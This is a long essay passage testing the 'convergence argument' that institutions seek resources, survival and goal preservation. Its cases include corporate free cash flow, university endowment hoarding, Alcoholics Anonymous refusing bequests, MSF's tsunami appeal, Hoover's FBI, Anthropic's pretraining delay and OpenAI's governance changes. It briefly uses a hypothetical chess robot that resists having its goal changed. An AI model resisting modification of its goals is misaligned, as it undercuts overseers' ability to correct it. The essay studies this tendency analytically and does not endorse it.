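Excess money is easier to identify in a firm than in an agency, because a firm's owners usually want profit. The financial economist Michael Jensen made an influential argument about this excess in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). Free cash flow is the cash left over once a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. A firm that takes in $100 million and needs $40 million to fund its worthwhile projects has $60 million of free cash flow.

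The owners would do best if the managers paid out the $60 million. Jensen argued that managers tend to keep it, because running a larger firm brings power and often higher pay, and because managers with plenty of cash don't have to ask investors for money and explain what it's for. His main example was the oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s, when companies kept spending heavily on exploration despite poor returns and bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil, for instance, bought the company that owned the Montgomery Ward department stores. Jensen's remedy was debt, which commits managers to paying the money out.

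Oil income is an imperfect test, though, because high oil prices might also have made more exploration look sensible. In *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994) looked for money that arrived without changing a firm's prospects. They found eleven firms that had received large sums from winning or settling lawsuits. With perfect capital markets, such a windfall shouldn't affect what a firm invests in, since investors would already have funded any good project.

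The firms mostly kept the money, and they spent much of it on acquisitions that turned out badly. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that managers were trying to keep their firms alive and independent, with themselves still in charge. They found it hard to reconcile the firms' behavior with another explanation, that managers had good projects that outside investors couldn't recognize and could finally pay for them.

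This is good evidence that some managers keep resources their firm has no profitable use for. It also gives a motive close to the one in the convergence argument, except that the managers pursue their own goal at the owners' expense. But the sample was only eleven firms, and larger studies have produced mixed results. In 1999, Jarrad Harford found that American firms with unusually large cash reserves were more likely to attempt acquisitions, and that their bids destroyed about seven cents of value for every excess dollar they held. In the same year, Tim Opler and colleagues found that excess cash had little short-term effect on spending of any kind. Firms that ran it down usually did so because they were losing money, which suggests that firms often hold reserves to cover losses.

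A much larger natural experiment went against Jensen's prediction. In 2004 Congress temporarily let American multinationals bring home foreign profits at a very low tax rate, and they brought back around $300 billion. Dhammika Dharmapala, Fritz Foley and Kristin Forbes estimated in 2011 that 60 to 92 cents of each extra dollar went to shareholders, even though the rules were supposed to stop firms from using the money to buy back shares. Investment and hiring didn't rise. These were big companies with attentive investors, and many could already have borrowed against the foreign profits, so the money was less of a windfall than a court award. Still, their managers could have used it to buy unrelated businesses, such as department stores, and mostly didn't.

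### The quiet life

If managers want to build empires and only their firms' owners restrain them, they should expand their firms when that restraint weakens. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003). From 1985, about thirty American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, so managers had less reason to fear that a buyer would replace them for performing poorly.

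The design relies on the fact that an American company follows the corporate law of the state where it is incorporated, which may not be where its factories are. Two factories in the same town can therefore belong to companies under different takeover laws. A local slump hurts both, but a new takeover law affects only one. Bertrand and Mullainathan used census data on individual plants to compare changes at plants whose companies came under a new law with changes at plants whose companies did not.

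Companies didn't expand when their managers gained more protection from takeovers. Wages rose, especially for white-collar workers. Companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that the typical manager would rather avoid difficult decisions than build an empire. A manager whose job is safe can avoid confronting workers over a factory closure or taking on the months of extra work needed to open a new one.

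This counts against the prediction about resources, because managers had more freedom to pursue growth and didn't use it. They did benefit at the owners' expense, but the benefit was an easier working life. A later study by Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller (2010) found the same pattern of rising wages and costs, but only in industries with little competition. Firms in competitive industries showed no significant decline in performance, presumably because competition kept their managers from relaxing.

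These laws may not have protected managers much. A 2017 study by Matthew Cain, Stephen McKeon and Steven Solomon covered five decades of takeovers and found that laws of this type had no discernible effect on hostile bids. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry argued in 2018 that many firms already had other defenses, and that results based on these laws can change once researchers account for those defenses and for court rulings. If the laws barely changed the threat of takeover, it is unclear why managers would have reacted to them. The quiet life is a plausible account of how protected managers behave, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looked in 2003.

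The windfall study and the quiet-life study seem to contradict each other, since managers bought companies in one and did little in the other. Todd Gormley and David Matsa offer a way to reconcile them in *Playing It Safe?* (2016). Their study, which also relies on the disputed laws, found that managers protected by those laws tended to make acquisitions that reduced their firm's risk of financial distress, even when shareholders lost money on the deal. A manager who wants to feel safe may buy an unrelated business because it will still earn money if the main one fails, and may avoid building a new plant because the plant could fail. On this reading, managers seek growth only when it makes them safer, which supports the prediction about survival better than the prediction about resources.

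### Firms that stay small

Large companies are a small minority of firms. In *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (2011), Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley studied small businesses using a survey of Americans who were still setting one up. About three-quarters said they wanted a business they could manage themselves or with a few key employees, rather than one that grew as large as possible. Many were starting a business for reasons such as being their own boss or having flexible hours, and most planned to offer an existing service to existing customers, as a new plumber or lawyer does.

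The timing of the survey matters because owners who have tried to grow and failed may say that they never wanted to, and these people hadn't had a chance to fail yet. Research on established firms has reached similar conclusions. Johan Wiklund, Per Davidsson and Frédéric Delmar (2003) surveyed managers of small Swedish firms and found that worries about employees' well-being affected their attitude to growth more than the money they expected to make from it. The researchers suggest that managers feared losing the friendly atmosphere of a small workplace.

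Money can still serve a plumber's goals. Most owners would accept a gift of $100,000, and many save for a bad year. But growth, unlike a gift, changes the owner's work. An owner with twenty employees spends the day managing them and has lost much of the independence that was the point of the business. Growth would get in the way of these owners' final goal, so their firms count against Goal Realization as well as Goal Pursuit, at least for growth. If each firm counts once, there are so many such firms that the prediction probably fails for firms as a whole.

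People can easily overestimate how many firms want to grow, because they mostly come across the ones that did. Suppose that 750 of 1,000 new firms want to stay small and keep four employees each. The other 250 want to grow, but only 25 of them reach 200 employees, and the rest stay at four. The firms that wanted to grow are a quarter of the total, but they employ about two-thirds of the workers. Someone who sampled firms by asking workers where they worked would therefore conclude that most firms want to grow. Forecasters should expect little appetite for growth among firms in general, but more among the firms that dominate an economy.

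### Universities that protect their endowments

Nonprofits have no owners to pay spare cash to, and a rich one can save indefinitely. *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Jeffrey Brown, Stephen Dimmock and colleagues, 2014) examines what American research universities do with their endowments. Most universities have a rule for how much to spend each year, typically around 5 percent of the endowment's average value over the last few years. Using an average limits how much a single bad year in the stock market reduces the teaching budget.

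Suppose a university has had an endowment of $1 billion for some years and its rule is to spend 5 percent of the three-year average, so it normally spends $50 million a year. If the endowment drops to $700 million, the average falls to $900 million and the rule allows $45 million. Brown and colleagues found that after losses like this, universities tended to spend less than their own rules allowed. In this example, the university might spend only $40 million. After gains, universities didn't spend more than their rules allowed. They also cut staff after losses, including tenured and tenure-track faculty.

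Brown and colleagues call this "endowment hoarding". A quick cut after a loss might be prudent, because the permanently smaller endowment in the example can support only $35 million a year. A university that spends less this year can also spend more later, and the economist James Tobin thought trustees had a duty to protect future students against the demands of present ones. But prudence should also have led universities to raise spending faster than their rules called for after a gain, and universities did not raise it that quickly.

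The law may explain part of the difference. In many states, universities traditionally could not spend from a gift whose value had fallen below the original donation, a rule that matters after losses but not after gains. This rule doesn't explain as easily why hoarding was strongest where the endowment was close to its value when the university's president took office. That pattern seems more likely to reflect presidents' reluctance to leave a smaller endowment than they inherited, a benchmark unrelated to how much money teaching and research need.

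The universities had the money and their own rules allowed them to spend it, but they cut faculty instead. This is the best evidence here of an institution protecting its resources at the expense of its work. John Core, Wayne Guay and Rodrigo Verdi found similar signs in 2006 at other nonprofits with unusually large endowments, which spent less on their charitable programs and paid their chief executives and directors more. They also found that these nonprofits weren't saving for expansion, because their programs grew no faster afterwards.

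## Institutions that limit their own resources

The universities that cut faculty to protect their endowments behaved much as the convergence argument predicts, but other institutions have turned down money or authority. An institution sets a voluntary resource limit when it refuses or caps resources it could have had.

An institution counts as limiting its own resources only if it could have obtained more and chose not to. A village choir that lives on its members' dues because it has no rich admirers doesn't count. Nor do most small firms whose owners don't want to grow, because they have never turned down a particular offer. A campaign that returns a donation over the legal maximum doesn't count either, because the law required the refund.

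The refusal also has to leave the institution with fewer resources than it would otherwise have, or it could announce a limit purely for publicity. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, the American Red Cross said it would stop raising money for relief at $400 million. It had raised about $150 million by then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charities Debate When to Say They Have Enough*, so the cap had not yet reduced its resources. It would do so only if donations reached $400 million and the Red Cross turned the rest away.

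Refused gifts are harder to count than income because an institution's accounts record the money it received but not the gifts it declined. The cases we know about are mostly ones that somebody wanted to publicize, so we can't use them to estimate how often institutions limit their own resources.

### Money that changes the mission

Alcoholics Anonymous, a fellowship of people trying to stop drinking, has twelve principles called Traditions. The seventh is that every group should support itself and decline outside contributions.

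Alcoholics Anonymous' *Tradition Seven* (2021) reports that the early members were broke, wanted large gifts and thought they deserved them. But the gifts they received caused trouble. Somebody gave them a hospital, and the donor's son almost immediately became its main patient and tried to manage it. One group received $5,000 and quarreled over it for years. Some groups were so alarmed that they refused to keep any money, although they still had to pay for meeting rooms.

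AA published the Traditions in 1946. Two years later, a woman left it $10,000 in her will. AA's central office badly needed the money, because the groups weren't sending enough to support it and its reserve was running out. Some trustees wanted to accept this gift and all later ones. Their opponents pointed out that living people had already set aside half a million dollars for AA in their wills. They feared that trustees with a full treasury would stop listening to the members, that members would stop contributing, and that the office would invent projects unrelated to helping alcoholics. The trustees refused the bequest and resolved to do the same with all such gifts in future. They would keep only enough for running expenses and "a prudent reserve".

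This case easily meets the definition. AA could legally have taken the money, and the office was short of funds. Newspapers praised the decision afterwards, but the trustees could hardly have expected praise to make up for the lost money. The story comes from AA itself, which tells it partly to encourage members to contribute, so some of the drama may be embellished. But the stated motive is more believable because the rule was written before the refusal, so the trustees weren't inventing a principle to justify a decision they had already made. *Respecting Money* (1957), an article warning that gifts would produce "a large paid bureaucracy", also gives this order of events.

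Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) also limits contributions from its own members. AA's *Contributions and Self-Support* lists the current caps as $7,500 a year for a member's contributions to the central board and $12,500 for a one-time bequest. Groups may give any amount. If the board needed $10 million a year, each living member could supply less than a tenth of 1 percent of it, so no member could influence the board by threatening to stop giving.

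AA has not limited its growth in other ways. It welcomes any number of new members and groups and wants them to last. Bill Wilson, its co-founder, said that the Traditions do for the group's survival what the Twelve Steps, AA's recovery program, do for each member's sobriety, and AA still quotes him. So AA's refusal counts against the prediction that institutions seek more money than they need, but its reason for refusing fits the prediction that they try to survive.

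### Enough money for the task

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that works in wars and disasters, asked people to stop sending it money for victims of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. MSNBC (2005) reported the request on January 4, 2005, nine days after the tsunami. According to MSF's later account, it made the decision less than a week after the disaster. The decision surprised other aid groups, and some criticized it.

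MSF's *One year after the Indian Ocean tsunami disaster* reports that the organization received €110 million, although a forecast had indicated that €25 million would pay for its programs in the region for the rest of 2005. MSF asked donors for permission to spend the surplus elsewhere, and only 1 percent of those it contacted wanted their money back. By the end of the year, it expected to have spent €24.7 million in the tsunami region and €65.4 million on other emergencies, including hunger in Niger and the war in Darfur.

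The forecast was about right, and the experience of other charities suggests MSF was wise to follow it. French government auditors later examined €323 million in French donations for tsunami victims, and Jarry (2007) reports that nearly half was still unspent at the end of 2005. The auditors blamed an excess of money.

But MSF did not limit its total resources. It asked people to give to its general emergency fund instead, and in the end it kept nearly all of the tsunami money. It turned down money that it could spend only on the tsunami response. MSF said at the time that it had an ethical obligation to use donations for the purpose for which it had raised them. Once the tsunami work had enough funding, a euro that MSF could spend anywhere was worth far more to it than another euro for the tsunami.

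MSF's preference for general donations over tsunami donations is close to what the convergence argument predicts, because the argument is about means that serve many different goals. MSF did take a risk, since some people moved by pictures of the tsunami would never have given to a general fund. Its choice meets the definition of limiting its own resources for tsunami donations, but not for money in general. An observer could have predicted this exception, because MSF had a published need, a forecast of its cost, and a rule against spending the money on anything else without permission.

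### Growth that costs autonomy

Government agencies sometimes refuse new work even when it comes with money. The political scientist James Q. Wilson collected examples in his book *Bureaucracy* (1989). He thought agency heads generally care less about size than about autonomy, meaning a task that clearly belongs to them and the freedom to do it their own way. Wilson had already objected in an earlier essay, *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, that theories like Niskanen's pay too little attention to what an agency does.

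J. Edgar Hoover, who directed the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) until 1972, kept it out of narcotics work, a large and growing field that would have brought more money and agents. A Kirkus review of Wilson's *The Investigators* mentions Hoover's wish to protect agents from temptation, since drug dealers have a lot of cash to offer. The policy consultant davekasten, reviewing Wilson's *Bureaucracy*, gives a second reason: the FBI could solve a kidnapping but could never "solve" drug trafficking. An agency that takes on an endless problem will face critics and investigations for as long as it has the job.

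According to the same review, Wilson also describes armed services that accepted lower budgets in return for less Pentagon oversight, and a Department of Agriculture that tried to give away the food stamp program, which made up two-thirds of its budget. The armed services' choice is the clearest trade of money for autonomy. Most food stamp money goes straight to poor families, so losing the program would have cut the department's spending on its own staff and offices by much less than two-thirds.

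Some agencies have fewer resources because someone else cut them. Wilson's essay describes how the US Army shrank from over eight million men to half a million after the Second World War, and elected politicians made that decision.

Hoover's refusal of narcotics work fits the definition, but with a large reservation, because he expanded the FBI in other areas. It grew from around 440 agents when he took charge in 1924 to several thousand when he died. A record of solved cases probably helped him get money from Congress, so refusing narcotics work may even have made the FBI bigger in the long run.

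It's more natural to see autonomy as protection for an agency's way of working than as another resource, and to count Wilson's cases in favor of the prediction about mission and against the one about resources. Autonomy could also be called a kind of power, so that an agency giving up money for autonomy is exchanging one resource for another. This seems too generous to the prediction, which is about seeking more money, staff, territory or authority. If the freedom to refuse those things also counts as a resource, every refusal confirms the prediction.

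### A delay and a proposal from AI developers

For companies that develop artificial intelligence, a more capable model is a resource because it earns money and helps with research on the next model. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but that stopping or pausing AI development altogether would be infeasible and undesirable.

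The delay was meant to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if needed. The company has also paused new model launches. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

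Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect and estimates that it is much smaller (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

| Measure | Status at Anthropic | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start pretraining six weeks late | Under way | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
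| Wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Adopted as an experiment | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait 60–90 days | Proposed for legislation | About 2 months, and 3.5–5 months |

The estimates for both waiting periods assume that the periods stay in force while AI development accelerates. The six-week delay has so little effect because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even a three-day postponement of dangerous capabilities would amount to only half a day for each week of delay. Anthropic could still have lost customers by releasing a product six weeks late, even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time.

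The delay probably meets the definition, but barely. No law required it, and Anthropic apparently could have started in November. However, a commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and was moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic also had reasons to want good publicity. It had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and it wanted Congress to pass the legislation proposed in Amodei's essay. The pause in launches is better evidence of restraint than the training delay, because a company can't earn anything from a model it hasn't released.

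OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and move past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text ("OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get", The Next Web, November 2026). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. The proposal is not a voluntary limit, because OpenAI has not refused anything by proposing that everyone stop at some point. It would become one if OpenAI held back a model that it could have built, and the evidence would be stronger if its rivals had not agreed to do the same.

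### Are these limits just good strategy?

A defender of the convergence argument can reply that all of these institutions were reasoning about means, as they should if the argument is right. AA's trustees refused the bequest because they thought a rich office would be bad for alcoholics.

Such a refusal can be rational. Suppose a charity's work is worth 1,000 units of good, and losing sight of its purpose would destroy half of that. A gift worth 2 units raises the risk of this by a tenth of a percentage point, an expected loss of 0.5 units, so the charity should accept it. But suppose accepting one gift makes it impossible to refuse the next 49. The 50 gifts together are worth 100 units, and the resulting wealth creates a 30 percent chance that the charity loses sight of its purpose, an expected loss of 150 units. The charity should then refuse the first gift, even though that gift would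 do more good than harm on its own. AA's trustees made the same argument when they compared the bequest to an alcoholic's first drink.

The defense can explain Anthropic's behavior as well. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined a developer who thinks that AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well if its own company gets there first, and 60 percent if a rival does. Such a developer shouldn't stop alone. But suppose that a delay would raise the 80 percent to 85. If *x* is the chance that the delay costs the company its lead, the delay is worthwhile when:

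85(1 − *x*) + 60*x* > 80

This holds if *x* is below 20 percent. A developer that reasons this way will accept delays that are short compared with its lead and refuse longer ones. It may also willingly sign an agreement that slows everyone down, because that removes most of the risk of falling behind. A company that cared only about profit might behave in much the same way, so a six-week delay is weak evidence of which kind of company a developer is. A delay long enough to give up the lead would be much stronger evidence.

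I think the defense succeeds, but it changes the prediction. If limits can be instrumentally rational, then the convergence argument predicts that institutions will seek useful resources until more would do harm, not that they will always seek more. That point varies by institution. For AA, any outside money was too much, for MSF the point was about €25 million for one disaster, and an endowed university may never reach it.

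The new prediction is also harder to test, because anyone can say afterwards that the money an institution accepted was useful and the money it refused wasn't. As with other exceptions, an observer must be able to identify the harmful resources beforehand. AA and MSF meet that standard, since AA had written down its rule two years before the bequest and MSF had a forecast. The FBI meets it less well, because many other police forces shared Hoover's reasonable worry about bribes and investigated drugs anyway.

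If AA's trustees were right to refuse large outside gifts, their refusal is evidence against Goal Realization for such gifts. It is not evidence against Goal Pursuit in general, unlike the cancer charity's refusal of tobacco money.

### What kept the limits in place

AA has banned outside money since 1948, but it has greatly raised its caps on members' gifts. SENY's *2023 Conference Committee on Finance* (2023), a presentation from AA's southeast New York area, lists eight increases in the cap on bequests between 1967 and 2019, from $100 to $10,000. Alcoholics Anonymous' *Conference approves increase to bequest limit* records the latest increase, to $12,500. That is more than 60 times the $200 allowed after the first increase, while American prices have risen only about tenfold. Still, $12,500 is trivial for an international organization, and the caps still prevent any member from becoming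 an important donor.

The people who might be tempted by a large gift can't easily change AA's rule on their own. Delegates set the caps at an annual conference, and the central office depends on groups that can stop sending money if they dislike what it does. Local bodies have more freedom, and large gifts do tempt them. AA Grapevine's *Too much cash?* (2022) describes a local office that learned a member had left it $150,000. Its board first said it could take only $10,000, but people kept thinking about the rest.

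The FBI's limit had much weaker support, since it depended mainly on Hoover and on attorneys general who let him have his way. In January 1982, ten years after his death, Attorney General William French Smith gave the FBI authority over drug crimes alongside the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). DEA's *History 1980-1985* (2021) notes that this raised the number of federal agents available for drug work from 1,900 to almost 10,000. The Department of Agriculture never managed to get rid of food stamps. An agency can decline work only while its principals allow it, and a government that needs drug dealers investigated may find a refusal as frustrating as a power grab.

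MSF's limit applied to a single disaster, so it didn't need to last. Anthropic's limit has to last at least until January, and so far little outside the company enforces it. Publicity helps somewhat, because employees could expose a fake delay, and Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. But the company set the limit and can lift it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against its own interests. The 14-day wait will test that willingness better than the training delay, because Anthropic will have to accept the wait again with every new frontier model, and two weeks will set the company back further as AI research speeds up.

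## Goal preservation and mission drift

AA's trustees refused a bequest because they feared wealth would change what AA did. The convergence argument predicts this sort of caution. Just as the chess robot has reason to resist having checkers added to its goal, the founders of a charity that lends to the poor have reason to write their purpose into its charter, hire people who share it and turn away investors who don't.

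Mission drift, a lasting shift in an institution's activities away from its stated purpose, seems to contradict this prediction. People have accused political parties, unions, charities and socially minded companies of it for more than a century. If they are right, many institutions fail to protect the goal that, in the convergence argument, gives them a reason to survive.

An institution's goals can drift even if nobody in it changes their values. Suppose a tenth of the charity's staff leave each year, regardless of length of service, and their replacements come from banks. After ten years, about 35 percent of the original staff remain (0.9^10). Each employee may have held the same values throughout and argued for them at every meeting. The employees would then have preserved their goals, as instrumental convergence predicts, even though the institution had not.

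### Drift, learning and goal displacement

An institution can change what it does without drifting from its mission. The differences between kinds of change are easiest to see in a single case, such as a lender set up to help poor women.

| Type of change | Example | Has the lender left its purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | It finds that its borrowers need a safe place to save more than they need loans, and offers savings accounts | No |
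| New method | It replaces weekly meetings with payments by phone | No |
| Goal displacement | Loan officers chase a 99 percent repayment rate by refusing anyone who might default | Often, perhaps without noticing |
| Mission drift | Most of its loans go to shopkeepers with property to pledge | Yes |

Learning is the hardest to tell apart from drift, because leaders who have drifted usually say they have learned something. The claim is easier to believe when the lesson goes against the institution's interests, as when a lender decides it should serve people who bring in less income. If a lender keeps concluding that its mission requires whatever its investors want, it may be right, but its word is weaker evidence of learning.

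The sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). A bureaucracy needs its officials to behave predictably, so it trains and rewards them for following rules. The officials come to value the rules for their own sake and keep following them even when this defeats the rules' purpose. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Officials ruled that Balchen couldn't become an American citizen because his service on the American expedition had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence.

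Merton described goal displacement as a process in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". The convergence argument assumes that agents keep their instrumental and final goals separate. If officials stop distinguishing between them, they may continue to seek money and institutional survival after both have stopped being useful to the mission. Goal displacement can therefore make institutions pursue survival more, and protect their missions less, than the convergence argument predicts.

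### Leaders and allies

Robert Michels thought that every large organization undergoes something like mission drift. *Political Parties* (1911) sets out his "iron law of oligarchy", with Germany's Social Democratic Party as the main case. A party with hundreds of thousands of members can't settle everything at meetings, so it hires full-time officials. They learn to run the treasury, the newspapers and the party congress, while most members are busy and glad to leave the work to them. Many of the officials had been manual workers and would have lost income and standing if the party had provoked the state into banning it, as the state had banned its organizations from 1878 to 1890, and they had to go back to their old jobs. This made them cautious, and Michels concluded that "from a means, organization becomes an end".

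In August 1914 the German Social Democratic Party's deputies voted to fund the kind of war they had promised for years to oppose. They had reason to fear a ban, and a few days earlier the party had sent its co-chairman, Friedrich Ebert, to Zurich with some of its money. But many deputies also believed that Germany was defending itself against Russia, and many of their voters wanted to fight. The vote fits Robert Michels's argument that parties come to put their own survival ahead of their original aims, but self-protection was only one of several possible reasons for it.

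Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, generate cheap electricity and develop a very poor region. Private power companies wanted it abolished. According to Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the agency protected itself by giving control of its farm programs to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby that mostly served better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organization's decisions as a way of "averting threats to its stability or existence".

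These allies defended the TVA in Washington and helped it keep its electricity program. In exchange, its farm programs favored larger farmers and neglected tenants and Black farmers. The TVA also opposed other federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers, and gave up much of its plan for public land around its reservoirs.

A leader who cared mainly about cheap electricity might have made the same bargain, so the bargain doesn't show that anyone put survival ahead of the mission. It may not have been drift either, because Harcourt Morgan, one of the TVA's three original directors, may have wanted this farm policy from the start. He had been president of the University of Tennessee, which ran one of those agricultural colleges.

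### Testing the iron law

Michels claimed that a few leaders take control as an organization grows, and that they then change its goals to suit themselves. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) tested both claims on wikis, websites that their readers can edit. It examined every edit to 683 of the largest wikis hosted by the company Wikia between 2004 and April 2010. These were volunteer projects that anyone could join, so it should have been difficult for an oligarchy to form in them.

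Larger wikis were less likely to appoint new administrators. The odds fell by 19 percent for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of contributors. If the logarithm is natural, a wiki with ten times as many contributors had odds about 38 percent lower. Holding the total number of administrative edits constant, a 1 percent increase in accounts was associated with 3 percent more of those edits being made by administrators. That estimate can hold only for small changes, since administrators can't make more edits than the total.

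A 1 percent increase in accounts was also associated with administrators reversing 5 percent more of the changes made by experienced contributors, again for a given number of changes. Shaw and Hill treat this as a sign that leaders were imposing their own goals. This evidence is weaker than their results about who held power, because an administrator who reverses an edit may be defending the wiki's original purpose. For example, if a wiki about a television series becomes popular and contributors start filling it with celebrity gossip, founders who delete the gossip are preserving the wiki's goal. A small entrenched group could therefore help some organizations avoid drift. A better test would compare what each wiki covered in its first year with what it covered later.

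The best-known exception to the iron law is the International Typographical Union, which represented American printers. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in *Union Democracy* (1956). The union had two organized parties, and its members regularly voted incumbents out. Printers worked unusual hours and spent much of their free time in one another's clubs, so they could organize without the leadership's help. Officers also earned little more than members, so one who lost an election could return to a job almost as good.

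One such union shows that the iron law has exceptions, but Lipset and his coauthors chose it because it was so unusual. The case also bears mainly on Michels's claim about who holds power. Officers who can lose their posts without much hardship have less reason to put the organization's safety ahead of its purpose. But members can also vote for mission drift if their goals differ from the founders'.

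### Lending to the poor

Microfinance institutions lend small sums to people ordinary banks turn away, and many of them began as charities. Suppose one charges 25 percent interest and spends $20 to administer each loan, whatever its size. Ignoring defaults and the cost of borrowing money, a $100 loan brings in $25 in interest and leaves a profit of $5, while a $1,000 loan brings in $250 and leaves $230.

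Now give the lender $100,000 to lend and $12,000 a year in rent and other fixed costs. If poor borrowers take the $100 loans and shopkeepers take the $1,000 loans, it has these options:

| Policy | Poor borrowers | Shopkeepers | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans only, at 25% | 1,000 | 0 | Loses $7,000 |
| Both kinds, at 25% | 610 | 39 | Breaks even |
| Large loans only, at 25% | 0 | 100 | Gains $11,000 |
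| Small loans only, at 32% | 1,000 | 0 | Breaks even |

A manager who cares only about the poor might well choose the second policy, because the first would eventually close the lender and leave the poor with nothing. If the cost of administering a loan then rises to $25, small loans earn nothing, and the lender needs about 54 shopkeepers to break even, which leaves room for 460 poor borrowers. The lender has moved far from its purpose, though nobody there ever wanted to serve shopkeepers. Selection could produce the same result across an industry even if no lender changed its policy, because those making only small loans at 25 percent would run out of money, and the survivors would make larger loans on average.

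*Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) looked for mission drift in 11 years of data on microfinance lenders, using average loan size as the main measure. The trade publication MicroCapital gives the sample as 379 lenders in 74 countries, with an average loan of about $747. Average loan size had not grown across the industry, and lenders had not moved toward city customers or from group loans to individual ones. The only measure that changed was the preference for lending to women, which weakened.

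The pressure in the example appeared in their regressions, where higher costs and higher profits both went with larger loans. Perhaps lenders kept their costs low enough to resist it. But the data cover only rated lenders, with just four to six years of figures for each, so a charity that had moved to wealthier borrowers before its first rating would show no drift.

In 2011 Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch compared how 245 large microfinance institutions coped with the cost of government supervision. Their results suggest that profit-oriented lenders covered the cost by making larger loans and lending less to women, while lenders that relied on donations and other noncommercial funding kept serving similar customers and accepted lower profits. Because both groups faced similar pressure, this comparison is better evidence than a trend in loan size that whether a lender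 keeps to its mission depends on who funds it. More recent cross-country research has found that lenders adopting a commercial approach reach more borrowers but make larger loans.

Loan size is an imperfect measure of drift. Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz pointed out in 2011 that large loans may pay for small ones, as they do in the second policy above, and that good borrowers qualify for bigger loans over time. A lender can also drift while its loans stay small. The Mexican lender Compartamos, which began as a charity, sold shares to the public in 2007, and its early investors made very large profits. Its loans were still small and nearly all of its borrowers were women, but they paid interest of more than 80 percent a year, an extreme version of the fourth policy. Its defenders said that the profits would attract more money to lend to poor people, while Muhammad Yunus, the founder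 of Grameen Bank, compared it to the moneylenders that microfinance was supposed to replace.

### OpenAI

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a useful case because it wrote down in advance what it would do if its mission conflicted with its success. It began as a nonprofit in 2015. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It committed to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

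The following year, OpenAI's leaders decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, in which the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. If a $10 million investment grew to $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit.

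The nonprofit's control faced a severe test in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days, Altman returned and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The New York Times reported that when executives warned the company might collapse, the director Helen Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Goal preservation requires that reasoning, but the board couldn't act on it because the employees could leave and take most of what made OpenAI valuable with them.

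In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The board argued that the mission now needed far more capital and that investors providing that much expected ordinary shares.

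Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofits and former employees, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control. It quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as once saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". It also points out that Altman told Congress in 2023 that nonprofit control and the profit caps were safeguards for the mission. After talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control.

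| | Since 2019 | Proposed in 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The new corporation | The nonprofit, which appoints and can remove its directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares, with no cap |
| Directors' duty | The mission comes first | Balance the mission and shareholders' interests | The same balance, but only the mission counts on safety and security |

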